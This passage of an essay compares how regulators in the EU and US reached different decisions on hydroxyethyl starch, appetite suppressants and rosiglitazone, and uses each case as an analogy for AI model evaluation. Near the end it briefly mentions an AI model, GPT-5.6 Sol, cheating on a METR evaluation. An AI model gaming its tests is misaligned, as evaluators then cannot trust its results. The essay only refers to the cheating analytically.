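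The CMDh members from 12 EU countries, Iceland and Norway signed EMA's *Divergent statement*. The 12 included Sweden and the United Kingdom but not Germany, which had started the first review. The dissenters defined an unmet medical need as a specific group of patients who would do worse on the available alternatives, and said that no country had identified one. Some countries had instead described what their doctors preferred to use. The dissenters also worried that training courses run by the makers could work as advertising and increase HES use where it had fallen.

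The CMDh had reversed itself within five months without new evidence that HES was safer. It had received more information about national practice and the makers' plan for restricting supply, but it changed its position because it saw medical need differently and had more confidence in the restrictions. The Commission had influenced the result by asking about medical need and the restrictions. National regulators could plausibly claim to know more about how these applied in their own hospitals than specialists in drug safety, who could say how often patients on HES needed dialysis.

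In July 2018 the Commission made the new restrictions binding. Makers had to train staff, accredit hospitals, put a warning on each package and study whether doctors followed the restrictions.

### 2022: misuse falls, but the EU suspends the drug

The new study covered 1,851 patients who received HES between May 2019 and September 2020. They came from 32 accredited hospitals in nine countries, so it tested the restrictions where staff had already completed the training. Doctors followed the rules more often than in the earlier studies:

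| Share of use that broke the rules | Studies assessed in 2017 | Study of 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 69–77.5% | 23.9% |
| Patients with critical illness | About 9% | 3.5% |
| Patients with impaired kidneys | 5–8% | 2.2% |
| Patients with sepsis | 3–4% | 1.0% |

The PRAC warned against close comparison because the studies differed, but the apparent improvement was large. The committee still recommended suspension in February 2022. EMA's *PRAC non-interventional imposed PASS final study report assessment report* (2022) shows wide variation between countries behind the average. In the German hospitals, 5.7% of prescriptions broke the rules, compared with 39.9% in France, 81.6% in Italy, 85.0% in the Netherlands and 94.1% in Belgium. The Dutch figure came from one hospital and the Italian and Belgian figures from two each, so they are poor guides to national practice.

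The study did help explain why doctors broke the rules, one of the main points on which the PRAC and CMDh had disagreed in 2018. Staff at all the hospitals had completed the training, and nearly all prescriptions followed the dose limits. One Belgian hospital used HES outside its licence as part of its standard treatment protocol. Interviews at five Belgian sites confirmed that doctors gave it during caesarean sections to prevent low blood pressure, and two Dutch sites confirmed that they used it in heart surgery. Doctors in these hospitals were not breaking the rules out of ignorance, so more training was unlikely to stop them.

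The deliberate breaches in Belgium and the Netherlands mostly involved caesareans and heart operations, whereas the strongest evidence of harm came from patients with sepsis or critical illness. Doctors may have given HES to some of these septic or critically ill patients by mistake or in an emergency. The PRAC was right that some doctors were ignoring the rules on purpose, but it had less evidence that they were deliberately giving HES to the patients at greatest risk.

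Nine PRAC members dissented. They took the fall in breaches as proof that the restrictions worked in some countries, and thought the makers' further proposals could deal with the rest. One proposal would have required hospitals in Belgium, France, Italy and the Netherlands to enter each patient's details in a database. Makers would then have supplied only hospitals where breaches stayed below 20%. The majority replied that hospitals would enter the data after treatment, too late to protect the patient, and that the paperwork would burden staff in emergencies.

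The reversal depended partly on new facts and partly on a judgement about how much misuse was tolerable. The PRAC accepted that perfect compliance might be impossible and wanted breaches to be proportionate to the risk, so it was open to argument whether 23.9% was a success or a failure. If regulators had agreed on a maximum before the study began, the result would have been much harder to dispute. By 2022 they had also tried training and accreditation, which in 2018 they could still hope would work.

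On February 23 the CMDh endorsed the suspension by a majority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.5.2022* (2022) confirmed it. Countries could delay the suspension for up to 18 months, until November 2023, if they considered this necessary for public health. Countries that delayed had to enforce the existing restrictions, and makers had to stop supplying any hospital that broke them. The delay gave countries that still claimed a medical need time to adjust, without reopening the scientific argument.

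### The trials that came too late

In 2013 regulators requested two trials, which the starch's manufacturers sponsored. The trials did not begin recruiting until 2017 and 2019, and both ended in 2022.

TETHYS, the trauma trial, could not settle much. Its organisers planned for up to 350 patients but randomised only 166, almost all in South Africa. In the main analysis, two of 79 patients on HES died or developed kidney failure within 90 days, compared with three of 68 on a crystalloid, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Pragmatic, prospective, randomised, controlled, double-blind, multicentre, multinational study* (2023). The trial met its target of non-inferiority, meaning that HES was not worse by more than an agreed margin, but that margin was 15 percentage points. About 4% of the crystalloid group had one of these outcomes, so a true rate of 19% on HES would have fallen just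 within the margin.

PHOENICS was much more informative. Buhre and colleagues gave HES or a crystalloid to 1,958 patients during major abdominal surgery at hospitals in ten European countries, and neither doctors nor patients knew which fluid was given. The main measure was how far the kidneys' filtering rate fell in the first three days. It fell by an average of 3.4 units with HES and 1.0 with the crystalloid. The adjusted difference was 2.4 units (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.9). HES had a small but measurable disadvantage, well within the 8.1-unit margin the researchers had agreed with the EMA.

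After 90 days, 35% of patients in each group had died or suffered a major complication. After a year, 8.6% of the HES group and 10.1% of the crystalloid group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients on HES needed slightly less fluid, and 26% of them needed drugs to support their blood pressure or heart, compared with 35% of the crystalloid group.

PHOENICS supports the makers and the PRAC's 2013 majority on safety in surgery. Its results weaken the argument that evidence from sepsis should settle the question for every patient. They give less support to the claim that patients need HES, because those who received it did not live significantly longer or have fewer major complications. The 2018 dissenters had predicted that the trials would not show a substantial benefit, and they were right on the main outcomes. The results also call for some caution because Fresenius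 Kabi, one of the makers, helped analyse the data and write the paper, although the double-blind design limited the opportunity for bias during treatment.

Buhre and colleagues published the PHOENICS results in October 2025, more than three years after the suspension. They had excluded patients with sepsis, impaired kidneys or critical illness, so the trial could not show whether ordinary hospitals would avoid giving HES to such patients. To have the suspension lifted, makers must demonstrate that HES does more good than harm in a clinically relevant group and that they can protect patients at higher risk. PHOENICS helps meet the first requirement but not the second.

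## How much evidence it takes to block a drug: 377 licensing disputes and a court ruling

Hospitals had used hydroxyethyl starch for decades before European regulators disagreed about it. Regulators also disagree about drugs not yet on sale in their countries. In those disputes, EU law allows a country to refuse to accept another's assessment only because of a "potential serious risk to public health".

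### What counts as a serious risk

The test applies in two procedures. In mutual recognition, one country has already licensed the drug, and the others have 90 days to recognise its licence. In the decentralised procedure, which dates from 2004, no country has licensed the drug. The company applies in several countries at once, and one of them, the reference member state, has 120 days to draft an assessment for all of them. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a country that objects to explain its reasons in detail to the other countries and to the company.

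The directive leaves the definition to the European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006). The guideline defines this risk as a "significant probability" that a serious hazard from the drug, in its proposed use, will affect public health. A hazard is serious if it could kill or disable people, put them in hospital, cause birth defects or leave lasting signs.

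The guideline then makes the meaning much broader. Regulators must weigh the hazards against the benefits, so even a harmless drug can fail if the company hasn't shown that it works. A country can also object to unreliable manufacturing, misleading instructions, or a generic (a copy of an existing drug) that hasn't been shown to be equivalent to the original. But a country can't object merely because the assessment could have been better or because its own national policy is stricter.

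The Commission did not set a number for "significant probability". A one-in-a-thousand chance of liver failure might be significant for a headache pill and acceptable for a cancer drug. According to the guideline, regulators may interpret the same data differently.

*Prescrire International* (2006), a journal that reviews medicines, argued that the test was too permissive. It criticised a draft whose only listed contributors were three pharmaceutical industry associations. According to the draft's examples, a country could not normally object because a company had failed to compare its drug with an existing treatment, or to show that it was any better. Countries might therefore have to accept a drug tested only against a placebo. In the Commission's defence, a licence certifies that a drug is good enough to sell, not that it is the best available. But doctors who have only a placebo trial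 can't tell whether patients would do worse if they switched from an existing treatment to the new drug.

The same test applies when countries disagree about a major change a company wants to make to an existing licence. According to EMA, the chair of the CHMP appoints one rapporteur to represent the reference member state and another to represent the objecting country, so both sides help write the assessment. If the company wants to end the dispute by withdrawing its request, it has to do so everywhere, not just in the country that objected.

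### What happened to 377 disputed drugs

*An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015) covers all new applications that regulators completed under the two procedures between 2006 and 2013. Two of the researchers classified the objections independently, then settled their differences.

Of 10,392 applications, 377 (3.6%) led to a dispute in the CMDh. The countries reached agreement in 272 of these, and 239 of the drugs received a licence. The other 105 went to the CHMP, where 68 drugs received a positive recommendation and 37 applications ended in refusal. Applications failed in 12% of the disputes that countries settled among themselves and 35% of those they couldn't settle. In total, 70 disputed drugs (19%) got no licence, because regulators refused the application or the company withdrew it.

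The result depended heavily on the kind of objection:

| Main objection | Disputes | Applications that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Equivalence to an existing drug | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Too little data to support the proposed uses | 34 | 7 (21%) |
| Safety concerns | 19 | 0 |
| Overall balance of benefits and risks | 18 | 1 (6%) |
| Dose | 12 | 0 |
| Manufacturing quality or packaging | 38 | 3 (8%) |
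| Wording of the product information, or procedure | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Objections of several kinds | 88 | 15 (17%) |

Surprisingly, none of the 19 safety disputes failed. If they had failed at the average rate of 19%, this would have happened only about 2% of the time. That calculation somewhat overstates the evidence against luck, because the safety row stood out only after a search of the whole table, but luck is probably not the full explanation.

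Ebbers and colleagues counted only whether a drug got a licence, so their results don't show that regulators ignored safety. A country that objected on safety grounds and won a strong warning, or a ban on use by pregnant women, would appear in the table as having lost. Regulators often settle for changes of this kind. *Enabling appropriate use of antibiotics* (Opalska, Kwa and colleagues, 2020) covers 15 EU reviews that aimed to limit antibiotic resistance, all of which ended with restrictions on use. New wording can reduce a known risk, but fixing a badly designed trial usually requires a new study, and the CMDh has only 60 days.

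The type of drug matters too. Generics made up 78% of all applications, and regulators generally already know the side effects of the original drug. Countries disputed only 3.1% of generics, compared with 10.5% of drugs with a full set of their own data. But 20% of the disputed generics failed, compared with only 6% of the disputed drugs with full data. The case for a generic rests mainly on the claim that it works in the same way as the original, so its maker has little else to offer if the evidence for that claim is poor. Safety concerns may also have played a part in some of the 88 disputes that involved several kinds of objection.

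The failure rate also varied with the country that wrote the assessment. None of the 37 disputed drugs that Sweden assessed failed, compared with 29 of the 54 that Denmark assessed. The countries may have handled different kinds of drugs, so the difference doesn't prove that Denmark did worse work. Companies still have reason to care about it, because they can choose their reference member state.

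### Why disputes became rarer

The share of applications that led to a dispute fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. One optimistic explanation is that companies learned what regulators wanted and regulators learned to agree earlier. The guideline on serious risks may also have helped.

Part of the fall probably came from a change in procedure. Disputes followed 8.6% of mutual recognition applications but 1.8% of decentralised ones, which became the majority from 2008. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that a country is reluctant to change the terms of a licence it has already granted, whereas in the decentralised procedure it hasn't granted one yet. The researchers couldn't separate this effect from the others because the public statistics were not detailed enough.

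Companies may also have withdrawn applications before a dispute could start. Official statistics leave out these early withdrawals, so the researchers surveyed 58 companies. The 16 that replied reported on 208 applications, of which 11% had failed before reaching the CMDh. In the main study, 0.7% of all applications failed after a dispute began. If the survey is even roughly right, more than ten applications failed beforehand for every one that failed in a recorded dispute. But the survey is weak evidence, because most companies didn't answer and the generic makers' association declined to take part.

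If regulators had just stopped raising weak objections, a larger share of the remaining disputes should have ended in failure. That share rose from 17% in 2006–2009 to 24% in 2010–2013, but the later period had only 70 disputes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The decline in disputes isn't good evidence that regulators came to agree about risk. A count of public disagreements between AI evaluators would have the same weakness, because it would miss cases where a developer dropped a model after a private warning.

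### Artegodan: can regulators change their standard without new data?

A regulator that wants to withdraw an existing licence faces a different question, which EU judges took twelve years to answer in litigation over appetite suppressants.

Amfepramone and related drugs resemble amphetamine and make people feel full sooner. In 1995 Germany asked for an EU review because it suspected that they caused primary pulmonary hypertension, an often fatal disease of the blood vessels in the lungs. The CHMP's predecessor reported in 1996 that patients lost 2 to 5 kg on average and regained weight as soon as treatment stopped. Nobody had shown a long-term benefit. The committee still judged the drugs worth using in obese patients, for at most three months at a time, and the Commission ordered countries to add these limits to the licences.

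Belgium reopened the matter in 1997 after reports of damaged heart valves, mostly in patients who had combined several appetite suppressants. In May 1998 the committee's safety experts found no causal link between amfepramone and valve damage, and no change in the balance of benefits and risks. In 1999 the committee nevertheless recommended withdrawal. It now held that an obesity treatment must produce a significant weight loss lasting at least a year. Four members dissented and wanted to suspend the drugs instead, so that researchers could collect long-term data. The makers had offered to run new trials.

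By 1999, the committee's standard for judging the drugs had changed, while the evidence of harm had become weaker since 1996 and the evidence of benefit was essentially unchanged. The committee had earlier relied on a study that seemed to link the whole class of drugs to the lung disease. It now considered that study inconclusive and acknowledged that it had not covered phentermine, one of the drugs under review. Two new studies of benefit were too poor to add anything. In the one on amfepramone, only 29 patients received the drug and the drop-out rate was 25%.

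In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) annulled the withdrawal orders mainly because the Commission lacked the power to issue them. But the court also set out how much evidence a withdrawal requires.

The judges said that a company must prove a drug works and is safe before the drug goes on sale. Once the drug has a licence, the regulator must justify withdrawing it. The regulator needs "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about safety or efficacy, even if the science remains uncertain, but it doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmful. When new data raise serious doubts and tip the balance against the drug, the regulator must act.

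Under these rules, if a drug's trials leave it unclear whether the drug works, a regulator can refuse a first licence but may have to leave an existing one in place until it has positive grounds for doubt. Two AI evaluators with the same evidence could likewise disagree about a model merely because one assumes the developer must prove it safe and the other assumes critics must show it is dangerous.

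The Commission defended the change of standard by arguing that medical practice often changes without new data. Streptomycin can still act on the tuberculosis bacterium, for example, but doctors have stopped using it because they have better drugs. The Court of First Instance rejected this argument. It held that a new consensus among doctors could justify a withdrawal only if the consensus was based on new data or information, or if the regulator admitted in detail that its earlier assessment had been wrong. The judges also found that the guidelines supposedly recording this consensus did not contain the new standard. The guidelines mostly discussed the treatment of obesity as a whole, including diet, or the trials that makers of new drugs should run.

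On appeal, the Court of Justice ruled only on the Commission's power in *Commission v Artegodan & Ors* (2003), because the licences were national and the 1996 decision had changed only some of their terms. The court did not rule on the question of evidence.

Artegodan started selling amfepramone in Germany again in November 2003. It then sued the Commission for its losses, which it eventually put at about €1.4 million, and the courts had to return to the open question. In *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012), the Court of Justice held that the 2002 findings on evidence had never become final, and it reached the opposite conclusion. It ruled that if doctors agree on a new way to judge a drug, and by that standard doubt that it works, this can justify a withdrawal just as new data can. The Commission therefore had sufficient scientific grounds for the withdrawal but no legal power to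 order it. Artegodan received no compensation.

Without the 2012 rule, regulators would always need new data, and an outdated drug might stay on sale indefinitely, because a company has little reason to pay for a trial that would prove its drug fails by modern standards. But the Court of Justice was lenient about what counted as evidence of a consensus. It cited the committee's own guidance, its assessors' reports and its final opinion, which means a committee can create the consensus it needs by citing its own documents.

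Suppose an evaluator clears an AI model and a year later, with no new tests, decides that the original results show the model is dangerous, because most experts now take a certain capability more seriously. By the 2002 ruling's reasoning, the model stays on sale until someone produces new information, while by the 2012 ruling's reasoning, the change in expert opinion may be enough to withdraw it if the evaluator can document that change.

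### How likely must the danger be?

Neither court said how likely harm must be before a regulator acts. The 2002 judgment left the level of protection to the regulator's discretion, as long as its measures were proportionate and didn't discriminate. Using that discretion involves the same comparison of losses that gave different answers for the invented AI model Larch.

Let *p* be the probability that a drug is dangerous, *B* the cost of wrongly restricting a safe drug and *L* the cost of wrongly leaving a dangerous one on sale. By the same reasoning as for Larch, restriction is the cheaper choice when

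*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The threshold is 0.1 when *L* = 9*B* and 0.25 when *L* = 3*B*. If one regulator uses the first threshold, another uses the second, and both put the probability of danger at 15%, only the first restricts the drug.

Regulators can usually also narrow a licence instead of suspending it. Suppose that narrowing costs a fifth as much as suspension if the drug is safe, and prevents 70% of the harm if it is dangerous. With *L* = 9*B* again, the expected costs, in units of *B*, are:

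| Probability of danger | Leave the licence alone | Narrow it | Suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Narrowing has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 3% and 23%. With numbers like these, a regulator can take a safety concern seriously and still grant the licence. This may have happened in many of the 19 safety disputes.

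The calculation assumes that doctors follow the new restrictions. If the restrictions prevented only 20% of the harm, narrowing would never be the best of the three options. In 2018, the PRAC and the CMDh disagreed about whether training and accreditation would keep hydroxyethyl starch away from the wrong patients. Two regulators can therefore agree on the probability of danger and on how harmful each wrong decision would be, and still disagree about what to do because one trusts the safeguards more.

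### The precautionary principle and its critics

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a possible risk before anyone has established whether it is real or how serious it is. The Court of First Instance called it a general principle of EU law that puts health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. In the formula, that priority means leaving the company's lost sales out of *B*. If lost sales made up half of *B* in the example above, leaving them out would lower the threshold from 10% to about 5%.

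EU authorities have applied the principle with little evidence. They banned several antibiotics from animal feed because bacteria in animals might become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. According to *Precautionary principle*, a review of the case law, nobody could establish scientifically whether this risk was real or how serious it was.

In 2017 the PRAC recommended suspending four gadolinium contrast agents, which doctors inject to make MRI scans clearer. Small amounts of the metal had stayed in patients' brains, but the review found no signs of harm, according to a Bulgarian Drug Agency notice, *PRAC concludes assessment of gadolinium agents used in body scans*. The committee cited the lack of data and an earlier link between gadolinium and a serious disease in people with kidney problems, AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Pull linear MRI contrast from market,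 European group says*. American regulators were still planning a public meeting on the agents, according to Citeline's *Gadolinium Imaging Agents Face EU Suspension*.

The formula makes the PRAC's position easier to defend. More stable gadolinium agents were available, so many patients would have lost little from an unnecessary suspension. When *B* is small, a low probability of harm is enough to justify action.

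Critics object that the principle gives no guidance when both choices endanger health. The makers of amfepramone argued that withdrawing it would leave obese patients with only two drugs, orlistat and sibutramine, which were newer and less well tested. Events supported their concern when regulators began a procedure in March 2002 to withdraw sibutramine on safety grounds. The Court of First Instance partly accepted this kind of argument, saying that the need to preserve a range of treatments is a reason to keep a drug on sale when there is no solid evidence against it.

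It is also hard to predict how much doubt will be enough. Ferri (2025) finds that some basic features of the principle remain unclear even though it is now part of EU law. The evidence required varies between fields. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities could take emergency measures against a genetically modified crop only if it was "evidently" likely to pose a serious risk (Agence Europe, *GMO products cannot be banned...*). The gadolinium agents might well have avoided restrictions under that stricter test.

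The best argument for precaution is that a regulator can lift a needless suspension but can't bring back patients who died while it waited for proof. Companies are also better placed than patients to produce the missing evidence, and a suspension gives them a reason to do so. But a needless suspension can last for years. The hydroxyethyl starch trials took about a decade to produce results, and few companies will pay for a large trial of an old, cheap drug.

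Precaution is hardest to apply when the possible harm is enormous. If *L* is 999 times *B*, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and a regulator would have to block any product unless it was more than 99.9% sure the product was safe. Few tests can provide that much confidence. EU courts avoid this result for drugs already on sale by requiring concrete evidence of a problem, however bad the feared outcome. That works tolerably well for medicines, because companies must test them on patients before getting a licence and doctors report side effects afterwards. Evaluators who wait for concrete evidence of an AI catastrophe that has never happened may wait too long, but if they demand near-certainty of safety, they may never clear a capable model. An AI developer that writes its own danger thresholds also decides which of these mistakes it would rather risk.

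## Rosiglitazone: Europe and the United States read the same evidence differently

EU judges could rule on amfepramone because the company, the Commission and the member countries were all subject to the same courts. No court or committee has authority over both the EMA and its American counterpart, the FDA. In 2010 the two agencies disagreed about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, and each agency's answer applied only in its own territory.

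Rosiglitazone lowers blood sugar by making the body respond better to insulin. The FDA approved it in 1999 because trials had shown this effect, but those trials were too small to show its effect on the heart. This mattered because more than 65% of people with diabetes die of cardiovascular disease. According to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, the European regulator asked in 2000 for a long-term study of heart disease and death, which became the RECORD trial.

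### The 2007 meta-analysis

Nissen and Wolski (2007) pooled 42 other trials in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* while RECORD was still running. They had only summary counts of events, many from unpublished trials in GSK's online registry. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 patients on other treatments or a placebo.

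Heart attacks were slightly less common on rosiglitazone in those totals (0.55% against 0.59%), but the totals are misleading because the trials differed in length and in the share of patients who received rosiglitazone. ADOPT ran for years, which left more time for heart attacks, and only a third of its patients received rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski therefore compared the groups within each trial and then combined the comparisons. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), and the odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 1.64 times as high (0.98 to 2.74).

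They acknowledged most of the weaknesses. Few of the trials were designed to study the heart, and most had no central committee to verify reported heart attacks. There were so few events that reclassifying a handful could change the result.

Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, tested how far the result depended on choices that any competent statistician might make. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if *p*, the probability of a difference at least that large when the drug has no effect, is below 0.05:

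| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski's original | *p* = 0.03 | *p* = 0.06 |
| Only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between groups | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.03 |
| All eligible trials, including 12 more with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths | *p* = 0.06 | *p* = 0.16 |

The second row leaves out trials such as ADOPT, which compared rosiglitazone with other diabetes drugs, so a difference could reflect either harm from rosiglitazone or benefit from the other drugs. The third row adds trials in which nobody in either group had an event, which the original method had to drop because calculating their odds ratios would mean dividing by zero. Both choices are defensible, and they move the result in opposite directions. The rule for which heart attacks to count could also matter. Another team had found a significant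 increase in heart attacks in four longer trials (*p* = 0.02), but when Friedrich and colleagues applied Nissen and Wolski's counting rule to the same trials, *p* rose to 0.07.

Almost all the estimates still pointed towards harm, so the argument over statistical significance made the analyses seem to disagree more than they did. In the second row's comparisons, the drug caused about one extra heart attack for every 476 patients, with a confidence interval from 244 to 10,000. A regulator could reasonably act on a risk of one in 244 and ignore a risk of one in 10,000.

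Another objection concerns patients who left the trials early. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* reports that, of 54 rosiglitazone trials presented to the FDA in 2010, 66% had a higher drop-out rate in the control group. Doctors therefore had less time to observe heart attacks in those control groups, which could make rosiglitazone look worse than it was.

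### RECORD and the events it may have missed

In July 2007, an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart problems, but voted 22 to 1 to keep it on sale. The FDA added a prominent warning. The FDA and its European counterpart then waited for the results of RECORD, a trial that had randomly assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone plus one standard diabetes drug or to two standard drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea.

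After an average of 5.5 years, patients in the two groups had been hospitalized for cardiovascular problems or died of them at almost the same rate. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). That was within the 1.20 margin the researchers had set in advance. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). This interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated, so RECORD was much weaker evidence against their estimate than its main result suggested. RECORD also confirmed that rosiglitazone increased heart failure, which nobody seriously disputed.

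RECORD was open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The committee that judged the events did not know, but it saw only the deaths and hospital stays that local doctors reported. A doctor who trusted the drug might attribute chest pain to indigestion, and the committee would never hear of it. FDA reviewers thought the trial had recorded suspiciously few events. One of them, Thomas Marciniak, had read patients' files and concluded that staff had mishandled cases, mostly in rosiglitazone's favour.

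### A split vote and two decisions

In July 2010 the FDA put the question to 33 advisers at a joint meeting of two committees. Twelve voted to withdraw rosiglitazone and ten to keep it with new warnings and restrictions on who could have it. Seven voted only for stronger warnings, three voted for no change, and one abstained.

Withdrawal was the most popular option, but 20 of the 32 who chose an option wanted to keep the drug on sale, and 22 wanted at least new restrictions. A simple vote on withdrawal would probably have failed, and so would a vote to rely on warnings alone. If the options are ordered from lenient to strict, restriction was the one that could have won a majority against the option on either side of it.

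On September 23, 2010, the FDA announced that it would restrict rosiglitazone, and the EMA announced that its CHMP had recommended suspending the drug throughout the EU. Under the FDA's restrictions, new patients could take rosiglitazone only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they had decided with their doctor not to take pioglitazone, a similar drug. Existing patients could continue if they were benefiting and understood the risks. The CHMP concluded that the drug's risks now outweighed its benefits. Because its use was already restricted, the committee could not identify further restrictions that would make the heart risk acceptable.

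Both agencies took the heart risk seriously and had the meta-analyses and RECORD. They disagreed about whether tighter rules could limit the drug to patients whose expected benefit outweighed the risk. The PRAC and the CHMP disagreed about the same question for strontium ranelate. On rosiglitazone, neither agency had to defer to the other.

The FDA also suspended TIDE, a trial designed to measure the drug's effect on the heart. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes a large double-blind trial as the definitive way to measure the heart attack risk. Giving patients a drug for research is hard to justify when regulators think it may cause heart attacks, but without TIDE the agencies had to go back to the data they already disagreed about.

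### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The FDA usually follows its advisers' votes, though it doesn't have to. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later decisions and found that 262 (88%) agreed. Of the 207 votes on first approvals, 25 differed from the FDA's decision. In 20 of those, the FDA approved a drug the advisers had voted against, and in the other five, the advisers had supported a drug that the FDA never approved.

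In many of the 20 cases, the FDA did not simply overrule its advisers. A year after the vote, it had not approved 58 of the 66 drugs with a negative vote, and the median wait for those it did approve was 700 days. New evidence could arrive in that time, though the agency rarely asked the advisers to review it. The FDA did overrule its advisers on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib. They recommended waiting for trial results, and it approved both drugs before those results came in.

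The FDA followed its advisers' vote in 23 of 26 decisions on safety. In the other three, it declined to take the action its advisers wanted, such as stopping pharmacies from selling certain inhaled forms of epinephrine without a prescription.

High agreement doesn't prove that the advisers changed the FDA's decisions. They may have predicted what it would have done anyway, and the FDA chooses when to convene them and what to ask. It held 50 advisory meetings in 2012 and only 18 in 2021.

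### Re-examining RECORD's raw records

In 2010 the FDA also ordered GSK to pay for an independent review of every death, suspected heart attack and suspected stroke in RECORD. GSK hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group that runs and analyses trials. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes how the review worked.

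Duke's team first looked for events that the original committee might never have seen. A computer program searched the trial database for signs of them, including side effects that had not led to a hospital stay, and coordinators read the paper files separately. The two searches found 2,101 possible heart attacks and 496 possible strokes, many of them duplicates.

GSK removed any mention of the patient's treatment from the files, and Duke checked that none remained. Two doctors then judged each event independently, and if they disagreed, at least three others settled it by consensus. The doctors applied both RECORD's original definitions and new ones from the FDA, under which a heart attack could count even if the patient never went to hospital. Nobody from GSK or the original committee sat on the panel, and its members did not learn who had taken rosiglitazone until they had finished.

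The results barely changed, as Mahaffey and colleagues report:

| Outcome, using RECORD's definitions | Original hazard ratio | Hazard ratio after re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Cardiovascular death | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
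| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

With the FDA's definitions, the ratio in the first row was 0.97 (0.79 to 1.18).

The two panels often disagreed about individual patients. Of the 251 deaths that both classified, they gave the same cause for 199 (79%). When a patient with cancer died after a long gap in the records, the original committee tended to blame the cancer, while Duke's doctors recorded the cause as unknown, which the trial's rules counted as cardiovascular. The number of cardiovascular deaths therefore rose from 131 to 184, with 28 of the additional deaths in the rosiglitazone group and 25 in the other, so the comparison between the groups barely changed. Evaluators can disagree about one case in five and still reach the same overall answer if their disagreements affect both groups about equally.

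This was good evidence that the original committee had not hidden a harm by misjudging the events in the file, but much weaker evidence about events that never reached the file. Duke sent 127 requests for more information about deaths. Hospitals ignored 43 and answered 61 by saying they had nothing to add, and the replies to the rest changed only seven classifications. Some research groups had disbanded, and privacy rules in some countries blocked access to records. A search for patients who had dropped out of contact added 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833, or about 1%. Duke's doctors thought they had enough information about fewer than half of the deaths.

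The second reading could not fix RECORD's lack of blinding or its limited number of patients. The confidence interval for heart attacks still ran from a 20% reduction to a 59% increase. GSK's funding and the original investigators' role in writing up the results are also reasons for some caution, although the blinding of the second reading limited what either could influence.

A second evaluator could re-examine an AI test in much the same way, by rescoring the saved transcripts without knowing which model produced them. Rescoring would have been enough to compare METR's three ways of handling GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but it would not reveal an ability that the first evaluator had failed to elicit.

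### The FDA relents and Europe does not

In June 2013 the FDA showed the results to a new panel of 26 advisers. Thirteen voted to loosen the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to keep them, and one to withdraw the drug. That November the agency announced that it would lift the restrictions on who could take rosiglitazone, because the re-examined trial had not shown a higher risk of heart attack with rosiglitazone than with standard diabetes drugs. The FDA dropped the last special requirements in 2015.

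Europe's suspension stayed in place. To end it, GSK would have had to identify a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks, and recounting RECORD's events could not do that. The FDA had based its restrictions partly on doubts about how RECORD's staff had handled the events, so evidence that removed those doubts was a reason to relax the restrictions. The same findings could therefore change the FDA's decision but not Europe's, even if both agencies read them correctly.

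More data did not reconcile the two positions. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, obtained individual patients' records from 33 GSK trials with 21,156 patients. The odds of heart failure were 1.54 times as high on rosiglitazone (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.09). The odds of a heart attack were 1.17 times as high (0.92 to 1.51), or 1.09 times (0.88 to 1.35) when the researchers added trials for which they had only summaries. The patient records also contained more heart attacks and fewer cardiovascular deaths than GSK's summaries, so Nissen and Wolski's 2007 analysis had used imperfect counts. The best estimate for heart attacks was now lower than theirs but still uncertain.

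By then the question mattered less to patients. Companies had withdrawn rosiglitazone in most countries and doctors rarely prescribed it, though it was still available in the United States, as Wallach's team noted on The BMJ's website. The dispute had more influence on later drugs, because the FDA began to expect makers of new diabetes drugs to run large trials of heart outcomes. In 2015 one of these trials unexpectedly showed that a newer class of drugs, the SGLT2 inhibitors, helped prevent heart failure, according to AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk*.

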